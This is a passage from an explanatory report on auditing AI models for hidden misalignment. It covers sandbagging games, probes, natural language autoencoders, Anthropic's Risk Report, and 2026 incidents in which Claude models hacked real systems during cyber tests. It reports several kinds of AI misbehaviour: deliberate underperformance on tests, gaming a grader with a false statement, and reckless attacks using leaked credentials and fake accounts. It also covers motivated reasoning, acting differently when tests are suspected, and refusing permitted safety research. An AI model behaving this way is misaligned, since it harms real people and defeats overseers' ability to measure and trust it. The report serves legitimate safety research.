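But the team couldn't establish that the probes were detecting deception, so it gave their results little weight. In Baobab, the probes reacted to quirks of style. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. On Oak, the probes' scores did not rise when the team told the model to perform badly, so they failed the team's own check.

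The probes produced a useful result on Cedar but contributed almost nothing to the verdict on it. Auditors would benefit from more accurate probes and from a way to tell when to trust them. The word "reliably" in Anthropic's 2027 target should arguably cover both.

The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models against black-box detectors but not white-box ones. This reasonably represents a developer who keeps interpretability out of training, as Amodei recommends, but it makes the game a poor guide to how well probes would work against a model that had learned to evade them.

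The most effective method was to train a model on one correct example of the task and see whether its scores jumped. Cedar's scores rose enough to convince the team that it had been holding back, and Maple's results correctly lowered suspicion. But Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science test, and the trusted Llama model gained as much on a reasoning test, though neither had been holding back. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on Oak's hacking challenges. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. When the team later tried the method on the hacking challenges, Oak gained about 35 points.

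Success with this method wouldn't clearly count towards the 2027 target, because the evidence is a change in test scores and the auditor doesn't learn what was happening inside the model. An outsider would still need access to the model's weights, or at least permission to train it, to use the method.

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train models on examples of the test task before trusting their scores. This training removes underperformance even if nobody has detected it. It worked on both Cedar and Oak, and it does no harm if an honest model improves too. However, models that underperform for their own reasons might resist the training better than these two did, and some open-ended tasks have no agreed correct answer to train on.

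The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they knew the answers. In Cedar and Oak, some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusals. The ordinary Llama model that both were made from also had a suspicious-looking feature. Its most active feature on the tests concerned explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although it wasn't refusing anything. A blue team could easily have flagged that model as well. The researchers disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped.

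The researchers say they can't estimate general detection rates because the two games involved only ten models and one blue team. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither had to work out when to do it. A model that decided to underperform on its own might leave traces in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the investigation. The researchers think today's models probably couldn't underperform undetectably without specific training, but they offer no strong assurance.

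### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Games like these matter because developers use them to argue that real models are safe. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and includes Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February.

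That rating rests partly on the claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises how each adjective is defined. Misalignment is unknown if Anthropic has no reason to think it likely exists. It is severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that people would expect to see it during training or testing.

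Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim, each with its own verdict on how likely such misalignment is:

| Source of evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Training processes designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

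Anthropic notes that it trained earlier models in similar ways and saw no misalignment of this kind. It also argues from deliberately misaligned models, since researchers have to go out of their way to make a model pervasively misaligned, and the result tends to be conspicuous. In February, Anthropic had already cited the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models as evidence. It argues that a problem this broad would have shown up during its current training processes. It also argues that it has tested its alignment assessment thoroughly, that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the assessment only partly, and that its models haven't simply learned to pass it.

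The game with Anthropic's saboteurs supports the assessment, at least for misalignment that the model doesn't try to hide. Cedar shows that people can build a model with a broad problem that black-box methods don't easily reveal. The red team worked hard to produce that problem, so Cedar isn't evidence that one like it would arise by accident. But it does make failing to find a problem weaker evidence that none exists.

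How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on the hit rate. If b is the chance of a problem before the audit, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

chance of a problem after a clean audit = b(1 − H) ÷ (b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F))

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a problem before an audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 90% of problems, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects only 37%, the lower bound from the saboteur game, a clean result lowers the chance to 6.5%.

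Combining several kinds of evidence can help a great deal, if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks would miss a problem 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, four clean results lower the chance from 10% to about 0.1%. If all four fail together whenever a model is good at hiding, the chance falls only to about 3%. (These figures are invented. Anthropic gives verbal ratings for these claims.)

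Anthropic's four reasons are closer to the second case than their number suggests. Earlier models, training and the assessment are reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment. They therefore rely on another claim in the report, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Its evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. As thezvi notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

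The definition of "pervasive" also makes the claim easier to defend. A model that behaves badly only when it is confident that it isn't being observed could count as having context-dependent misalignment instead, which Anthropic covers in a separate claim that it holds with less confidence. Ordinary readers may think "very unlikely" applies to this kind of model too, which is the kind people usually worry about.

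### How much depends on interpretability

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the headings of the report's eight main claims or the four reasons for this claim. Most of the argument concerns how Anthropic trains its models and what they do. Without the interpretability evidence, the reasoning from earlier models, deliberately misaligned models and training would remain largely intact.

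Interpretability is a small part of the overall argument, but it is important to the premise that models aren't hiding anything, on which several other claims depend. Behavioural tests are weak evidence for that premise, and using tools that turn activations into text or altering the activations can partly make up for this.

That is a supporting role, and it is less demanding than the 2027 target. To support Anthropic's argument, white-box tools need only make it less likely that the behavioural evidence is misleading, whereas the target requires them to find most of the problems.

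### Criticism from METR and others

According to Mowshowitz's commentary, METR's reviewers agreed with the report that the risk is low but questioned its methodology. These positions are compatible, since a reviewer could think today's models are too limited to cause a catastrophe undetected and still distrust Anthropic's reasoning. But a flawed method is a problem for later reports, because Anthropic will presumably reuse it on models whose risk is less obviously low.

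Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mainly to wording and clarity. Anthropic had a more substantial exchange with the same organisation earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed the February sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied a second version of that report on 3 March, and the reviewers expected the company to update the public report to match.

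Mowshowitz agrees that pervasive misalignment, as Anthropic defines it, is very unlikely, but mostly because he thinks people would probably have noticed it by now. He doubts, though, that Anthropic would always notice trouble. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

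He also worries that developers who know what an assessment measures will end up shaping their models to pass it, even if they never train on it directly. Anthropic asked Claude to review the Risk Report before publication, and the review raised the same concern.

Anthropic addressed some of this criticism in advance in its list of limitations. It said that it may have underestimated its models' covert capabilities and their awareness of being tested, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. Anthropic also rated the overall risk "low", although its claims taken at face value implied "very low", because it was less certain than before. Mowshowitz agrees with that adjustment but complains that elsewhere the company concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

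## Automated auditors and tools that put activations into words

Bowman needed only two hours to catch Anthropic's three saboteurs, because Petri had already produced and scored the transcripts. Most audits take people much longer. Anthropic spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Outside testers had far less time. UK AISI tested an early snapshot over three working days, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Apollo Research received its first version less than two weeks before the release. That version's outputs so often mentioned being tested that Apollo would have needed substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. These would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

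Human audits scale badly because the number of models keeps growing and each new model has more capabilities to check. Developers have therefore started giving this work to AI agents.

### How an auditing agent works

By July 2025, Anthropic had built three auditing agents, each a language model with instructions and a set of tools. One of them, the investigator, worked much like a human auditor. It chatted with the target model, searched its training data and looked up which sparse autoencoder features were active in its answers. It then formed a hypothesis from what it found, tested it with more questions and wrote a report. In one run, the features suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by going back to the model to check.

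Anthropic tried the investigator on the game that four human teams had played earlier that year. Under realistic conditions, a single run identified the hidden objective 13% of the time. The investigator often failed because it fixed on an early idea and neglected others. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would do about as well if somebody could always recognise the correct answer among them (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). Anthropic pooled many runs, so probably the runs tended to make the same mistakes or some correct findings got lost in the pooling.

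Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the agents, like the human teams, depended on the training data even when they used the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that the grader in this test gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

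The other two agents did narrower tasks. One built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had already described, and 88% of its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The second held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. With only 10 behaviours tested, this result supports a lower bound of just 39% on the hit rate. A person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced and decide which ones mattered.

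### Which tools helped the agent in AuditBench

The 2025 game contains a single problem, so it can't show which tools are useful in general. AuditBench, with its 14 hidden behaviours, is much better for this. Some of the behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues chose, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

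The four training recipes combine two ways of teaching the habit (sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents) with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. For half the models, the organisers also penalised confessions during the concealment training, which made these models harder to audit.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit its ten guesses.

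| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

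The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the agent gives the target raw text to continue, with no user or assistant turns. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them through the target and returns the results. Without a helper, the same techniques made no difference.

Text completion worked partly because of how the organisers trained the models. It found the habit about 85% of the time in models trained on documents, probably because asking a model to continue a document leads it to reproduce material from its training documents. Its advantage was modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when the organisers had also penalised confessions. For this last group, the hardest, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Natural problems rarely come with such training documents, so that figure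 may be the better guide to how much the tools would help in practice.

The five white-box tools did worse, with an average benefit of about zero across all four groups of models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the milder concealment training, and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points in the groups where the organisers had penalised confessions. Much of this poor result came from honesty steering, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The other four tools added about three points on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance with only 14 behaviours.

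White-box tools helped a great deal in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user raised specific legislation. The agent found this habit in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy and found the habit in 8 runs. But two black-box tools led it to the habit in 15. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well all of them work.

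### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces good evidence but doesn't improve the agent's performance. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could write the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

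A tool could also lead agents to neglect methods that work better. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. They noticed much more often that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17), but less often that a model withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60).

In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the tests' expected answers without solving the problem. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a fairly strong hint, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model explicitly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

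People have the same difficulty. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, the blue team set aside a correct signal from the probes on Cedar. A hit rate therefore measures the tool and the investigator together, and a better investigator could raise it without any progress in interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku 4.5, which was not a strong investigator even at the time, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

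### How a natural language autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders gave the agent long lists of features to interpret, which Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter heavily before the agent could use them. A tool that wrote plain sentences would be easier for both agents and people to use. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and it was one of the two best white-box tools in AuditBench. But training it requires questions whose answers researchers already know, and they usually don't know what an activation contains.

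Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid this requirement. Training one works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target model on some text and copy out the activation h from one layer, at one token.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, at most about 500 tokens long.
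3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. The training procedure measures the squared distance between h and ĥ and adjusts both copies to reduce it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

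FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The paper's autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each. They train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training.

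The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main training took 16 high-end chips a day and a half. The verbaliser then generates hundreds of tokens about each token it examines, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Audits of real models often involve longer transcripts.

### Why the descriptions can be false

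This training procedure does not reward descriptions for being true. A verbaliser and a reconstructor that learn together could develop a code in which punctuation, for instance, carries information that human readers would not notice. In early experiments without the initial training on Claude's descriptions, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. The verbaliser also quotes the input to some extent instead of describing the activation, though the length limit stops it from quoting a long text in full.

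False details can also survive because they do little harm to the reconstruction, or even help it. Given a passage on the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage never mentions. The detail is wrong, but it still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the target model never represented.

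To test whether the descriptions contained a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also compared the verbaliser's claims about the input text with the text itself. A substantial share were false, and this share did not fall with training. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The researchers therefore advise users to look for repeated themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

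Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether their content affects what the model does. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations just before the second line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

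### Testing for unspoken evaluation awareness

The researchers couldn't check claims about what the model believes against a text, so they tested them indirectly. If the descriptions reveal that a model recognises a test, signs of recognition should become more common when the model has more reason to suspect one. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted a transcript as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation.

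Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Awareness also tended to fall when Claude rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when the researchers altered the activations that encode it.

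These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how often the model believes it is being tested. Sampling more tokens would raise every figure by giving the verbaliser more chances to mention an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple probe might detect the same awareness. They prefer the descriptions to asking the model afterwards, because it might lie, or work out only then that the transcript came from a test.

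### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the new autoencoder to agents playing the 2025 auditing game. They had trained it on general text that did not include the invented documents about reward models, and some agents also could not search the training data. To win, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

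Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations and found a mention of known reward-model biases. The gain of at least nine percentage points on this problem is the clearest measurement so far of white-box tools helping. The agents also read the cause from the model's activations instead of finding it in a document, which did not happen in the human game.

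The absolute success rate is still low. It is close to the 13% from 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 2025 agent was a different model and could search the training data. The tool helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a single cause, but it didn't help them find more of those habits.

The researchers' choice of layer probably mattered a lot. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for most of the paper's other experiments, produced text that mentioned individual habits but not reward models. A blind auditor who used only that depth might well have missed the cause, though one with enough computing power could train autoencoders at several layers.

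Agents with access to the right data did better by searching it. When they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. The autoencoder didn't help these agents, but it did help those that could search all the training data, because they tended to look in the wrong part of it.

Some problems may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even though its activations encode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether their method would find such a trigger, and a simpler tool such as a probe might do better.

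### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic had used an early version of the tool to audit Opus 4.6 three months before publishing the method. The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, although it wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. Unlike the games, this audit dealt with problems that nobody had implanted.

| Problem | What revealed it first | What white-box tools added |
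| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreporting the result of a tool | An automated behavioural audit | The probable cause, and evidence against a plan to deceive |
| Answering English messages in another language | The replies themselves | A hypothesis that led to faulty training data |
| Working out the right answer but repeatedly giving a wrong one | A review of training data | Evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer |
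| Refusing to help with AI safety research | UK AISI's tests of earlier models | Evidence that the model mistook the requests for harmful ones |
| Recognising tests without mentioning it | White-box tools | The finding itself |

In four of the five cases, people or behavioural tests noticed the problem and white-box tools then helped explain it. Explanations are valuable because a developer who knows the cause can often remove it. But under a strict reading of Anthropic's 2027 target, only the last case would count as interpretability detecting a problem.

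The first case shows how an explanation can prevent a false alarm. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model might be lying. Circuit tracing pointed to a more innocent cause. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and it relied more on that answer than on the tool's output. The deception features became active only after it had given the answer, so it seems to have registered the discrepancy without planning it.

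In the second case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed late-night message written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The descriptions made this a natural explanation to check, though someone might have guessed it from the replies alone.

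Unspoken evaluation awareness was the most important finding, because it affects how far anyone can trust the behavioural tests. UK AISI's results also suggest that a model may notice it is being evaluated without saying so. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of its interactions with the institute, against about 11% for the two earlier models tested. Yet when the testers showed it a real conversation and a simulated one, it identified the simulation 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

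Anthropic tried to measure how much Opus 4.6's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour by suppressing the activations that represent being tested. One version of this intervention moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audit, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from an operator. With the intervention, Opus 4.6 scored worse than an unmodified Opus 4.5, but its rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. The ordinary test scores may therefore somewhat understate the model's willingness to help with misuse. Another possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

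The intervention did not remove all the awareness. In the blackmail test, a simulation in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Anthropic measured very high unspoken awareness before the intervention and fairly high awareness after it. This seems to conflict with the May paper, in which the same model showed less awareness in the descriptions of its activations than in its written reasoning on that test. Both measurements used 50 sampled tokens per transcript, but different versions of the tool and different graders. The May team had difficulty designing a grader that could tell a mention of a test from a description of the task's format, so the February figure may be too high.

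### Interpretability in later system cards

A later card gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presents there as a large advance on Opus 4.6. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and put a variable at the top of its script stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a presumed grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

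This is close to the "smoking gun" that Amodei hoped interpretability would supply, since nobody had trained the model to cheat for the sake of an experiment. But a careful reader could have caught the false statement from the script alone, because it contained both the macro and the variable. The white-box evidence concerns the motive, and the researchers find claims of that kind hardest to verify.

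*Section 4a*, an online summary of the same card, reports more unspoken awareness. It cites white-box evidence suggesting that, in about 29% of the behavioural audit's transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware of crossing a line as it does so. If so, the cause is not simple ignorance of the rules, and teaching the model the rules again would probably not be enough.

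A critique of another card, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, warns that most of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same worry applies to natural language autoencoders. Claude wrote the descriptions that the verbaliser first learned from, a copy of Claude writes the new ones, and Claude models graded most of the results. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader for evaluation awareness on 97% of them. This shows that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but the descriptions could still be wrong. Anthropic has released its training code and finished autoencoders for several open models, so outside researchers can investigate further.

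## Real problems of 2026 and monitors that read activations

In the summer of 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real computer systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Nobody had trained them to do this for an experiment. Researchers can therefore use the incidents, unlike auditing games, to check whether auditors had noticed a natural tendency before it caused trouble, and whether interpretability could explain it once people knew what to look for.

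### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. They involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The organisers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, which is standard in such tests.

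In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. One company leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. During the incident, Mythos 5 generally wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated.

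Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that claim and said it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now describes two faults, which are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

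The best evidence of bias came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had said so about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It reliably gave up its original route only when a line in the tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

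Auditors had seen milder versions of both faults. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's admission that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from the final version. Mythos 5's system card also gives white-box evidence that the model was aware of crossing a line when it acted recklessly.

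Even so, Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. The auditors had identified the kind of problem but not how severe it could become, and a judge scoring the 2027 target would have to decide whether that counts as a detection. A developer needs to know both the kind of problem and its possible severity when deciding whether to release a model.

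Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not finish. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable. Its slightly worse scores on alignment evaluations were also a warning, but a faint one. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose that version. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

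### What interpretability added afterwards

Investigators had reason to doubt what Mythos 5 wrote, which is the situation Amodei wanted interpretability for. Anthropic applied two white-box tools to the transcripts, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The template lens measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

The researchers used the template lens to look for unstated doubt in sentences that called the environment simulated. Signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were high at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. They used the autoencoder to examine 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

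We would expect both results if Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down, but neither is strong evidence. The 19% figure has no matched control, and natural language autoencoders are known to invent details. The environment was also real, so the verbaliser could have inferred that it was real from information about the input in the activations, even if Mythos 5 never reached that conclusion.

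The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 about its situation. In 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly showed signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this description may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

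The research model provided a slightly better test. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but it continued with the task anyway in 210 of them. The researchers found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of those 210. They found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But if this comparison used only the 15 remaining answers, the same rate of about 5% would produce no signs about half the time.

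Anthropic calls its white-box results inconclusive on their own. It most trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. So seventeen months after Amodei's essay, investigators still relied mainly on what the models wrote and did, even though they had full access to the models, a known problem to investigate and some of the newest tools.

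Interpretability didn't reveal the cause either. Anthropic searched its training transcripts for biased reasoning and found mild forms, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it never identified a single root cause. The best lead came when researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of the alignment tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

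### UK AISI's July test

UK AISI discovered a similar incident in its own testing. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

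This time the internet access was deliberate. Nobody had told the models not to use it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

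*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had made an honest mistake. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

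Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", partly because the clearly invalid arguments they found all favoured carrying on. Their diagnosis largely matches Anthropic's, though they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. Anthropic's white-box tools therefore seem to have added little to the diagnosis. But Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of evidence they used come from the model itself and that it is unclear how to verify them. Better white-box tools could help verify such evidence.

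Both organisations then built simulations to see how common the behaviour was:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and because its automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. In both sets of results, Mythos 5 is the worst of the four and its successors appear to be better.

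The improvement may not be real, though. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. They may have behaved well because they recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell this apart from better alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its behaviour towards a real target is therefore hard to predict.

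White-box tools could help here by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When Anthropic suppressed activations thought to carry that suspicion, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Steering along random directions had no such effect. Repeating the experiment with Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in UK AISI's scenarios would give a better idea of how much these models have improved.

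Anthropic has continued to measure this kind of awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a white-box review of Claude Mythos 5.2 connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, which readers would need to adjust the audit's results.

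### The Hugging Face intrusion and a model OpenAI held back

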